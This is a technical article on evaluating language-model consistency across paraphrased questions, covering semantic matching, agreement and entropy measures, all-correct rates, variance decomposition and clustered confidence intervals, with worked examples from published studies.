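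Entropy comes out too low in small samples. Five outputs can't produce more than 2.32 bits, even if the system would give a hundred different answers to a hundred wordings. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) borrowed a correction from ecologists, who use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have not yet seen. If *n* outputs contain *k* different answers, *f* of which occur only once, the estimated total number of different answers is *kn*/(*n* − *f*). For the example clique this is 3 × 5 / (5 − 2) = 5, so other wordings may produce two more answers. McCabe and colleagues used samples of ten repeated outputs to one question and took the entropy of 100 outputs as the true value. On a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error of the uncorrected estimate ranged from 1.64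 to 2.04 across five models. A more elaborate version of the correction reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83.

### Comparing free-text outputs

All the scores that don't use an answer key depend on deciding which outputs match. This is easy in ParaRel because the model has to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation, so a program can check whether two outputs are the same word. Exact matching doesn't work reliably when a model can phrase its own answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same amount but have only digits in common.

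When a task has a definite final answer, a rule is enough to decide whether two outputs are equivalent. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two outputs as equivalent if they choose the same option or their final results are mathematically equal, even if their reasoning differs. For other text, testers need a program that compares meaning.

Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, kept the formula for agreeing pairs but replaced exact matching with several such programs. They compared the resulting scores with the verdicts of three volunteers, who had labeled 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent. A correlation of 1 would mean a program ranked the cases exactly as the volunteers did. The correlation was 0.32 for word overlap, 0.52 for a trained paraphrase detector, 0.54 for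 a comparison of embeddings, and 0.70 for entailment.

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects have similar lists. The lists are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The tester then has to choose a threshold above which two answers count as equivalent. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose similarity is above 0.75, a threshold chosen with the help of native speakers. But contradictory answers can also have very similar embeddings. For example, "It opened in 1997" and "It opened in 1998" differ by only one digit. In the 2022 experiments, the embedding score also barely distinguished the models. It ranged from 85.6 to 92.3 across models from one with 125 million parameters to GPT-3, while the entailment score ranged from 4.4 to 42.5.

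Kuhn and colleagues apply their definition of equivalence through two-way entailment, checking whether each of two answers entails the other. They join the question to each answer for context. A small language model then labels the relation from the first text to the second as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and does the same in the other direction. The answers count as equivalent only if both labels are entailment. On 300 hand-labeled cases from each of two question sets, the method was right about 93% and 95% of the time. It was right only 61% of the time on nonsensical answers, which the answering model produced when its outputs were made very random.

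This test can be too strict for longer answers. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives two correct descriptions of mammals, one of which adds "like humans and dogs". The longer description implies the shorter one but not vice versa, so the pair fails the test even though the descriptions are consistent.

A judge model is a general language model that receives both answers and a question about them. The tester can state in words what counts as agreement, and these standards vary a good deal. *VISTA* (2026) tells its judge to ignore differences in detail and compare the core claims. Zhao and colleagues require an exact match in tasks with fixed answers, but only a "similar meaning" in tasks such as summarization.

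The judge's instructions can also be unclear. In a 2026 study of medical questions, *Calibrated?*, the judge has to group answers that recommend the same drug class and separate answers that recommend different drugs. These rules conflict for ibuprofen and naproxen, which are different drugs of the same class. *Calibrated?* acknowledges that several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction.

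McCabe and colleagues compared the methods on answers from GPT-4o-mini, which answered 131 questions 100 times each. One person sorted the answers by meaning. On questions with more than one meaning among the answers, two-way entailment with a small model agreed with that person on 85% of pairs, and a judge model agreed on 84%. Agreement for embeddings ranged from 66% to 82%, depending mostly on the threshold. The entailment model and the judge are about equally good, at least on short answers, and the entailment model is cheaper to run. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that grouping mistakes shift the clique score, since splitting one answer into two groups lowers agreement and merging different answers raises it.

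### When matching pairs do not form groups

The share of agreeing pairs can be computed from a judgment of whether each pair matches. The share of the most common answer and the entropy also require sorting the outputs into groups, which makes sense only if matching is transitive, meaning that two outputs that both match a third also match each other. Strict equivalence is transitive, but a program's judgments may not be. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent.

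Suppose three outputs give a shop's opening date as "1998", "the late 1990s" and "1997". A judge that ignores differences in detail could well match "the late 1990s" with both "1998" and "1997", but it would not match "1998" with "1997", so no grouping of the outputs fits all three verdicts.

What happens next depends on the procedure. Kuhn and colleagues compare each new output with only the first member of every existing group, which saves comparisons but makes the result depend on the order. *VISTA* compares all pairs and puts any outputs that a chain of matches connects into one group. Its groups can therefore contain pairs that the judge rejected. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Evaluating Consistencies in LLM responses through a Semantic Clustering of Question Answering*, form groups by Kuhn and colleagues' method and then count the pairs that share a group. Counting pairs this way for the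 shop's three outputs gives very different scores:

| Procedure | Groups | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Use the pair verdicts directly | none | 2 of 3 |
| Compare with first members, "1998" first | 1998 and the late 1990s; 1997 | 1 of 3 |
| Compare with first members, "the late 1990s" first | all three together | 3 of 3 |
| Connect chains of matches | all three together | 3 of 3 |

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) removes some of the arbitrariness by starting with the most probable answer and comparing later ones with the most probable member of each group. It acknowledges that this assumes transitivity. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead gives a judge model all the answers at once and asks for one group number per answer. This format guarantees non-overlapping groups, but the judge still has to assign "the late 1990s"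 to a single group, and the tester can no longer see that the case was doubtful.

Kuhn and colleagues write that the problem was not noticeable in practice. They are probably right for short factual answers, most of which are clearly the same or clearly different. The risk grows with longer answers, which can partly overlap. Liang and colleagues describe a family of measures that avoids groups by treating outputs as points joined by lines, with each line weighted by the strength of the match. Averaging the pair verdicts is the simplest of these measures, and for free text it is a safer default than entropy.

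### Consistent but wrong

The main objection to agreement is that an inaccurate system can score highly on it. On a multiple-choice test, a program that always answers "B" has an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0 on every clique. Elazar and colleagues included a such a program as a baseline, which gives the most common answer for each relation regardless of the name in the sentence. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large was more than twice as accurate but had an agreement of only 61.1%.

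Training can also raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller version of BERT to give matching answers to paraphrases, alongside its usual task of predicting missing words. The model reached 64.0% agreement and 47.4% accuracy. When they left out the usual task, agreement rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the less accurate model.

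Even when every answer must be correct, the constant-answer baseline outscores three of the seven language models. Its all-correct rate is also 23.1%, because a constant answer that is right for one wording is right for all of them. The larger version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, is one of the three, at 22.5%. A constant answer scores well wherever one answer is correct for many cliques, so a tester should report the baseline's score.

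Constant answers are easy to spot because the system gives them to unrelated cliques. A misconception is harder to detect. BERT-large named "Microsoft" as the maker of Yahoo Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show. A model that has learned a common myth about swallowing watermelon seeds, one of the subjects in the TruthfulQA benchmark, may repeat it however the user asks. On that benchmark, Raj and colleagues found in 2022 that a model with 2.7 billion parameters was more consistent than one of the same family with 125 million (37.6% against 27.7% by the paraphrase detector) but less accurate (35.2% against 40.0%).

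Agreement is still useful because it can be measured without an answer key and puts an upper limit on accuracy. If only one answer to a question can be right, the correct outputs must all be in the same group, so the share of correct outputs in a clique can't be higher than the share of the most common answer. In the example clique, the most common answer accounts for three of the five outputs, so the tester knows without looking anything up that accuracy is at most 60%. It is 60% if Paris is correct, 20% if Lyon is, and 0% if Strasbourg is. Over many cliques, the all-correct rate can't exceed the share of cliques whose outputs are all identical.

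Agreement within a clique doesn't prove that the answers are correct, and disagreement proves that something is wrong only when there is a single right answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names one country for the first wording and the other for the second has made no mistake. Elazar and colleagues therefore measure consistency on only 31 of their relations and report the seven with several right answers separately. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (2023), which uses a revised version of ParaRel, also measures consistency only on single-answer relations. Even on these relations, two different answers can both be true, such as the city where someone was born and the country it is in. Elazar and colleagues accept that these don't contradict each other, although their formula would count them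 as a mismatch.

When there is an answer key, agreement on a "wrong" answer is sometimes evidence against the key. Zhang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer each GSM8K problem 50 times and picked out the 18 problems on which it was nearly always marked wrong but gave much the same answer each time. They checked these by hand and found that eight were mislabeled or ambiguous. On the other ten, the model had apparently kept making the same mistake.

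## How do clique scores become one number for a system?

A clique score describes a system's behavior on one question. To describe the whole system with one number, testers usually average the clique scores, so that every clique counts equally. They can also average over all the inputs, ignoring the cliques. If every clique has the same number of members, the share of correct answers comes out the same either way.

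Clique sizes often differ. Faghih and colleagues, for example, discard any paraphrase that fails their checks of meaning, and some questions lose more than others. Suppose a system answers all ten members of one clique correctly and both members of another incorrectly. It scores 10/12, or 83%, if the tester pools the inputs, and 50% if the tester averages the two cliques' scores. Pooling gives the first question five times the weight of the second only because it has more paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues avoid this by averaging within each clique before averaging over the cliques. But a score based on two answers then counts as much as one based on ten, even though it is a rougher estimate.

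An all-correct rate depends on clique size, so it is hard to interpret over a mixture of sizes, even when every clique has equal weight. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) cut every group of related prompts to four in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of simple tasks. This makes the groups comparable, but the choice of which prompt to cut can affect the scores. When none of a group's variants had a known flaw, they removed a redundant one that models passed most often, which made the test harder.

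### Minimum first or average first

Some testers write a few templates and use them for every question. They can then compute the accuracy for each template and see how much it varies. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports the standard deviation of accuracy across templates.

If the columns of the earlier grid are templates, system B looks perfectly stable on this measure. It misses once on each of the four wordings, so its accuracy is 80% on every wording, including the worst, and the standard deviation is 0. If the tester instead takes the minimum within each clique and then averages, B's five clique scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 20%. System A gets 80% in either order.

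The average of the minimums can never be higher than the minimum of the averages. With *s*ᵢⱼ for the score on wording *j* of question *i*,

averageᵢ (minⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ) ≤ minⱼ (averageᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ).

In each clique, the lowest score is no higher than the score on wording 1, so the average of the lowest scores is no higher than the accuracy on wording 1. The same argument applies to every other wording, including the one with the lowest accuracy. The average of the lowest scores equals that lowest accuracy only if the same wording has the lowest score, or ties for it, in every clique.

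In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize comparisons of whole templates for this reason. Their own measure, PromptSensiScore, averages the absolute difference in score over every pair of prompts for a question, then averages the results over all questions. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, each question's average is the share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. That is three of the six pairs in each of B's four imperfect cliques, so B scores (0 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.4. A scores 0. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model highly robust if it scores below 0.1.

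The appropriate order depends on who chooses the wording. A company that puts the same template around every customer's question needs to know each template's accuracy so it can pick the best one. People who write their own questions don't share a template, so the average of the minimums is closer to their situation, although it assumes that each person happens to choose the wording that scores lowest.

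Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, took the lowest score in each clique, then averaged across cliques. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark of everyday instructions and used a judge model to estimate how likely each response was to beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70b-chat's win rate averaged 29.2% over all eleven wordings, 9.4% over the worst wording of each request, and 54.9% over the best.

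No particular style of wording was consistently the worst. The same wording was the worst for all three Llama models in the test on only 2% of the requests, and for all seven models on almost none. Cao and colleagues also could not have computed an accuracy per wording, because the third paraphrase of one request does not correspond to the third paraphrase of another.

### Clique size and the independence baseline

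The all-correct rate falls as cliques grow, even if the system stays the same. If a system answers each member independently and is correct with probability *p*, it gets all *k* members right with probability *p*ᵏ, which is called the independence baseline.

| Average accuracy | 2 members | 4 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 60% |
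| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

A system with 90% accuracy can therefore have an all-correct rate of 81% on one benchmark and 35% on another without being less consistent on the second. An all-correct rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the clique size.

A system's all-correct rate can fall below the baseline. B's accuracy of 80% gives a baseline of 41%, but its all-correct rate is 20%, because it never makes two mistakes in the same clique. Each mistake can prevent at most one clique from being all correct, so the all-correct rate can't be lower than 1 − *k*(1 − *p*), which for B is 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. It can't be higher than *p* either, so A has the highest possible rate and B the lowest for a system with 80% accuracy on cliques of four.

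Real systems usually score above the baseline because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a system answers every wording of half the questions correctly and has an independent 80% chance on each wording of the other half. Its average accuracy is 90%, so with ten members per clique the baseline is 35%. But it gets every clique in the easy half and 11% of those in the hard half entirely right, so its all-correct rate is about 55%. A score above the baseline therefore shows that the system's mistakes cluster in certain questions, as almost any system's do, but not that it is unusually consistent.

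### Scoring subsets of a clique

A tester with cliques of different sizes can still compare them by asking the same thing of each: if someone drew *k* members at random, how likely is it that the system answered all of them correctly? If it got *c* of the clique's *n* members right, the answer is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The formula divides the number of subsets with only correct answers by the number of all subsets. For a system that gets nine of ten members right, the score at *k* = 4 is 126/210 = 0.6. The tester then averages over the cliques, with *k* no larger than the smallest clique.

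Raising the share of correct answers to the power *k* gives a different result, because it is equivalent to drawing members with replacement, which lets the same correct answer count several times. If three of four members are right, this gives (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32, although the system has failed one of the four. For B, it gives an all-correct rate of 45% instead of 20%.

The table shows the correct calculation for both systems.

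| Members drawn (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| System B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Independence baseline | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

At *k* = 1 the score is the average accuracy, and at *k* = 4 it is the all-correct rate. The values in between show how quickly the score drops as the system has to answer more wordings correctly.

*Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this calculation as the "consensus score". Its dataset, VQA-Rephrasings, contains 40,504 questions about images. People wrote three rephrasings of each question, so every clique has four members. A second round of annotators rejected rephrasings that were ungrammatical or had a different plausible answer.

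Under the consensus score's formula, three correct answers out of four earn a clique only half credit at *k* = 2. The caption of their results table, which describes the score as non-zero only if the system answers at least *k* rephrasings correctly, could be misread as giving full credit for *k* correct answers. *Contrast and Classify* (2020) uses the same score and also defines it as a fraction of subsets. The usual grader for these questions gives partial credit, and the consensus score counts an answer as correct if it earns any credit.

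The published scores for MUTAN, one of the systems in the test, are below.

| Members drawn (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score | 56.7% | 43.6% | 38.9% | 32.8% |
| Independence baseline | 56.7% | 32.1% | 18.2% | 10.3% |

These four scores can't all follow the definition. A clique with exactly three correct answers earns a quarter credit at *k* = 3 and none at *k* = 4, so the gap between those two scores implies that 24.7% of the cliques have exactly three correct answers. These cliques earn half credit at *k* = 2, so together with the 32.8% that are all correct, they would make the score at *k* = 2 at least 45.1%, but the published figure is 43.6%. The "at least *k*" reading doesn't fit either. It would mean that only 43% of MUTAN's answers earned any credit, while its average accuracy, with partial credit, was about 50%.

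The error is small compared with the gap between MUTAN's all-correct rate (32.8%) and its baseline (10.3%). As expected, MUTAN's mistakes cluster in certain questions. Shah and colleagues also found that training could change the all-correct rate much more than the accuracy. They trained systems to generate a new question from their own answer and then give the same answer to that question. For one system, BUTD, this raised the consensus score at *k* = 4 from 34.5% to 42.6%, while accuracy on the rephrasings rose only from 51.2% to 52.6%.

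Kelly and colleagues apply the subset formula to six runs of each prompt, computing C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), and multiply the results for the four prompts in a group. The product estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four per prompt, all succeed. The groups are not strict cliques, because a variant may have a different correct answer from the original. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly and averaged 85.8% on the group score. If each attempt independently had a 97% chance of success, the group score would be only 61%, so these models' failures must be concentrated in a few prompts.

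### Splitting the variance

The all-correct rate treats a clique with one mistake the same as a clique with four. A less severe approach measures how much of the variation in a system's correctness occurs within cliques and how much between them. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) bases a measure on this.

Let θ be the share of correct answers in a clique and *p* the average of θ over all cliques. If each answer scores 0 or 1, the total variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), or *p* − *p*². Subtracting and adding the average of θ² gives

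*p* − *p*² = (*p* − average of θ²) + (average of θ² − *p*²).

Because *p* is the average of θ, the first bracket equals the average of θ(1 − θ). This is the variance within cliques, which comes from differences in wording if nothing else changes between members. The second bracket is the variance of θ, which comes from some questions being harder than others.

The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both A and B. A's cliques are entirely right or entirely wrong, so θ(1 − θ) is always 0 and all the variance is between cliques. Four of B's cliques have θ = 0.75, which makes θ(1 − θ) 0.1875. The average over all five is 0.15, leaving 0.01 between cliques. Wording accounts for none of the variance in A's correctness and 94% of the variance in B's.

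Srikanth and colleagues' main measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the probability that a system is right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. Two random paraphrases are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)², so

paraphrastic consistency = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × (variance within cliques).

This gives 1 for A and 0.7 for B. But only 60% of the pairs of different wordings in B's cliques match in correctness, as the PromptSensiScore of 0.4 implies. The formula is exact if θ is the system's accuracy over all possible paraphrases. If θ comes from only four paraphrases, the formula also counts each one as a match for itself. Multiplying the within-clique variance by *n*/(*n* − 1) removes these self-matches. For B, the variance becomes 0.15 × 4/3 = 0.2, and the consistency falls to 0.6. The corrected measure doesn't depend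 on clique size on average, so it is easier to compare across benchmarks than the all-correct rate.

Paraphrastic consistency depends on accuracy. Without the correction, the variance within cliques can't exceed the total, so consistency can't be lower than 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is accuracy. This limit is 0.5 at 50% accuracy, 0.68 at 80% and 0.905 at 95%. An uncorrected consistency of 0.91 is nearly the worst possible for a system with 95% accuracy but very good for one with 50%. The correction lowers these limits somewhat when cliques are small, which is how B can score 0.6. The share of the variance within cliques compares systems of different accuracy more fairly.

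Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, a set of 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems, to measure consistency. In some problems, the system chooses the more plausible explanation of two events. In the others, it decides whether new information makes a statement more or less likely. Crowd workers rewrote only the explanation or the new information, and one of the paper's authors checked every result. The groups are looser than cliques. For example, "The man got a discount" and "The man saved 10% with a coupon" count as paraphrases because they have the same effect on how likely it is that the man is smiling at the checkout.

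Srikanth and colleagues tested several models, all now old. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each of four datasets, was the most accurate. Its accuracy on the paraphrases was between 78% and 88%, and its consistency was between 0.86 and 0.92. These figures imply that wording accounts for about 38% of the variance in RoBERTa's correctness on three of the datasets and 45% on the fourth. Curie, a small GPT-3 model, was about as consistent on three of the datasets (0.88 to 0.91), but its accuracy was only between 51% and 53% on all four, little better than guessing between two options.

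Training affected accuracy and consistency differently. Srikanth and colleagues compared RoBERTa models pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy and consistency both rose with more pretraining, and consistency rose fastest up to 100 million tokens. But consistency fell with more fine-tuning examples. Models fine-tuned on 5% of the examples or fewer were highly consistent because they gave the same answer to every problem. As models learned to tell the problems apart, their answers also began to vary with the wording.

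On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on paraphrases written by other models than on human-written ones, which differed more from the originals in wording and syntax. A consistency score based on model-written paraphrases may therefore overstate how consistent a system is on text written by people.

### Effect sizes

The measures so far treat all members of a clique alike, but others compare the original wording with the rest. A common one is the performance drop rate, the fall in score as a fraction of the original score. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that it is lopsided, because a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5% but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%. It is also undefined when the system gets the original wrong and some variant right, so testers leave those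 questions out.

Ackerman and colleagues instead use Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. With *o* for the score on the original and *v* for the average score on its variants,

*h* = 2 arcsin √*v* − 2 arcsin √*o*.

Dividing by π puts the result between −1 and 1, and the measure is symmetric and always defined. The average of the signed values shows whether rewording helps or hurts overall, and the average of the absolute values shows how large the effect is in either direction. If wording 1 is the original, B has a signed average of −0.04 and an absolute average of 0.44, while A scores 0 on both.

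The same pattern appeared in real models, though less strongly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 70B was right on 37% of the originals and 33% of the variants, some of which had typos or odd capitalization rather than being paraphrased. The signed average was −0.04 and the absolute average was 0.15. However, the scale is steep near its ends, so a system that gets the original right and one of ten variants wrong has an absolute value of 0.2, which counts as a "medium" effect by the usual thresholds.

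### Confidence intervals

A benchmark is a sample of the questions people might ask, so a score needs a margin of error. The usual formula for this margin assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to four wordings of one question aren't independent, because a system that lacks the knowledge to answer one will probably fail the others.

Repeating the five-clique grid 20 times gives 100 cliques and 400 inputs, and A and B still have 80% accuracy. The table shows 95% margins of error for that accuracy, in percentage points.

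| Calculation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 independent answers | ±3.9 | ±3.9 |
| 100 independent cliques | ±7.8 | ±2.0 |

For A, the first answer in each clique determines the other three, so the extra wordings add no information and the true margin of error is twice as wide as the ordinary formula gives. B's margin is narrower than the formula gives because all its cliques have similar scores. In general, with cliques of equal size, the margin depends on the variance between cliques divided by the number of cliques. Real systems are usually more like A in this respect, so ignoring the cliques makes results look too precise.

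Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for these "clustered" standard errors and applies it to results from Anthropic's models. The MGSM benchmark contains 250 math problems in ten languages, so its groups are cliques of translations. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and clustering them gave 1.62. The 2,500 items therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, where each group contains different questions about one passage, clustering tripled the standard error. *ASyMOB* (2025) is a benchmark with 35,368 variants of 100 math problems. Its margin of error is about 0.5% if the variants count as independent, and averages 2.4% with clustering by problem, after adjusting for difficulty and model strength.

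A bootstrap gives a margin of error for scores that have no simple formula. The tester draws a new sample from the results, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. The tester must draw whole cliques. If the tester redraws the four members within each clique instead, a clique with one mistake has a 32% chance of leaving it out and counting as all correct. B's all-correct rate would then average 45% instead of its actual 20%. Ackerman and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a score for each group first and then resampling the scores. Miller similarly recommends drawing whole groups when a tester uses only part of a benchmark to estimate the variance.

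Adding more paraphrases doesn't make up for having too few questions. With 100 cliques, an all-correct rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, however many members each clique has. Kelly and colleagues resample whole groups, and they have 544 prompts but only 136 groups, so the margin of error on a group score of 86% could be as large as 6 points. Their five best models score between 80.5% and 92.4%, and some models ranked next to each other may differ only by chance.

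When two systems answer the same cliques, the tester can get a narrower margin of error by subtracting one system's score from the other's in each clique and analyzing the differences. This removes the variation from questions that are hard for both systems. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides clustered and paired calculations of this kind for language-model tests.

Resampling cliques doesn't account for the choice of templates. Zhuo and colleagues used the same 12 templates for every question in a dataset, so every resample would contain the same 12. The resulting margin would reflect how much a score might change with new questions, but not with new templates.

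## What do clique scores reveal about question answering that accuracy hides?

Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models reworded questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). Nine are open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other four are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. All 13 came out in 2025 or earlier.

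Faghih and colleagues built their cliques in three stages. First, GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question several times, each time with a hint about structure (such as reordering the clauses) or tone (formal, casual, polite). A program then discarded any paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original. Finally, GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each remaining paraphrase was interchangeable with the original, and an entailment model checked that each implied the other. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed every stage. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdicts 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

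The models answered with deterministic decoding. For the math benchmarks, a program compared final answers, treating 0.25 and 1/4 as equal. For the factual benchmarks, four judge models labeled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three agreed.

Faghih and colleagues calculate accuracy for the original wording, as an average over the clique, and by majority vote, which gives each clique its most frequent label. The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose original wording gets a different label from the majority label. They also report the share of cliques with conflicting labels and the any-correct and all-correct rates.

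### Flips that cancel out

Accuracy averaged over the clique is usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference is 7.3 points. The individual labels change much more. Qwen-3 1.7B scores 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original wording and by majority vote, yet its mismatch rate is 23.12%. The published percentages imply the following counts for this case and two others.

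| | Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 385 | 1,040 | 970 |
| Correct in the original wording | 65 | 398 | 912 |
| Correct answers lost in the majority vote | 22 | 45 | 17 |
| Correct answers gained | 22 | 46 | 13 |
| Correct by majority vote | 65 | 399 | 908 |
| Changes between incorrect and not attempted | 45 | 54 | none |

GPT-4.1 loses 45 correct answers on SimpleQA and gains 46, so its accuracy changes by one question in 1,040. About half of Qwen's 89 changed labels are flips, and the rest are changes between a wrong answer and no answer. These last changes don't affect accuracy, which counts both as failures, but a user is better off with no answer than with a wrong one.

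A model's label for the original wording is sometimes unrepresentative of the clique. On average, 86.1% of Qwen's labels in a TruthfulQA clique match the majority label, so the label for a randomly chosen member would differ from the majority 13.9% of the time. The label for the original wording differs 23.1% of the time, so some of the mismatch reflects a systematic difference between the benchmark's phrasing and the paraphrases. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the label for the original wording differs from the majority less often than a random member's does (3.1% against 5.3%).

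Flips in both directions are also evidence about contamination, when a model has seen the benchmark's questions during training. A model that had memorized the original questions should lose correct answers when the wording changes but rarely gain any. Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorization can't explain all the instability, and their conclusion is convincing for the factual benchmarks. On GSM8K, however, every model's average accuracy over the clique was 3 to 6 points below its accuracy on the original questions. Memorization and faulty paraphrases could both have contributed to that drop.

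In Faghih and colleagues' main results, the highest rate of conflicting labels is 47.55% of cliques, for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K. On the same benchmark, GPT-4.1 has 94.0% accuracy on the original wording but conflicting labels in 15.05% of cliques.

These shares are probably too low. A GSM8K answer is either right or wrong, so the share of mixed cliques must equal the any-correct rate minus the all-correct rate. For GPT-4.1, the appendix gives those rates as 96.5% and 70.0%, so the share should be 26.5%. The appendix also reports conflicting labels separately for questions the model got right and wrong in the original wording, and those figures also combine to 26.5%. The same calculations give about 65% for Qwen-3 0.6B. Another appendix table gives GPT-4.1 an all-correct rate of 87.2%, which fits neither 15.05% nor 26.5%. Faghih and colleagues don't explain the differences, but the 70.0% rate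 has the most support. By any of these figures, GPT-4.1 gives conflicting answers to at least 9% of the questions, while its majority-vote accuracy is only 0.4 points below its original accuracy.

### The gap between any-correct and all-correct rates

The table shows how far apart the two rates can be. Where the appendix gives two all-correct rates, the table uses the one from the same set of tables as the 70.0% figure.

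| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average over the clique | Any correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 96.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 80.6% | 77.3% | 94.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen-3 4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7% | 38.6% | 63.0% | 16.9% |

GPT-4.1's all-correct rate on GSM8K is low compared with its accuracy because the cliques are large. With about nine members per clique and an average accuracy of 89.7%, independent errors would give an all-correct rate of only about 36%. As expected, the model's errors instead cluster in certain questions.

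Most of the errors, though, are in mixed cliques, where the model answers some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. GPT-4.1 gets every wording wrong for 3.5% of the questions, which accounts for 3.5 of the 10.3 points of error in its average. The other 6.8 points come from the 26.5% of cliques that are mixed, so the model fails on about a quarter of the wordings in a typical mixed clique. A benchmark that used one wording of such a question would most likely count the answer as correct, but a user who worded it differently would still get a wrong answer about one time in four.

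Models in the middle of the accuracy range have the widest gap between how many questions they answer correctly in at least one wording and how many they answer correctly in every wording. For Qwen-3 4B on TruthfulQA, these shares are nearly two-thirds and only a sixth. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since a model that gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong has little room to vary.

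### Does one success show that the model knows the answer?

Faghih and colleagues call the any-correct rate the model's "latent" capability. They argue that a model is very unlikely to produce a correct free-text answer by luck. A model guessing the capital of France, for example, would have thousands of cities to choose from. One correct answer is therefore strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, even if it fails to use that knowledge when the question is worded differently.

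The argument has the same weakness as Elazar and colleagues' reading of ParaRel, where models chose from a short list. Even when answering in free text, a model may have narrowed the answer to a few candidates, and some TruthfulQA questions need only a yes or no. The table shows the chance of at least one correct answer in nine independent attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in nine |
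|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 99.8% |

Deterministic decoding doesn't prevent such luck. If a model assigns two answers about equal probability, a small change in wording can change which one it gives.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes the same issue for repeated attempts at one math problem. With 8,192 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved every problem in a set about probability. But the correct answers in that set took only 30 different values, so repeated guessing would eventually have found them all. Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On a harder test with five kinds of problem, the same model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths.

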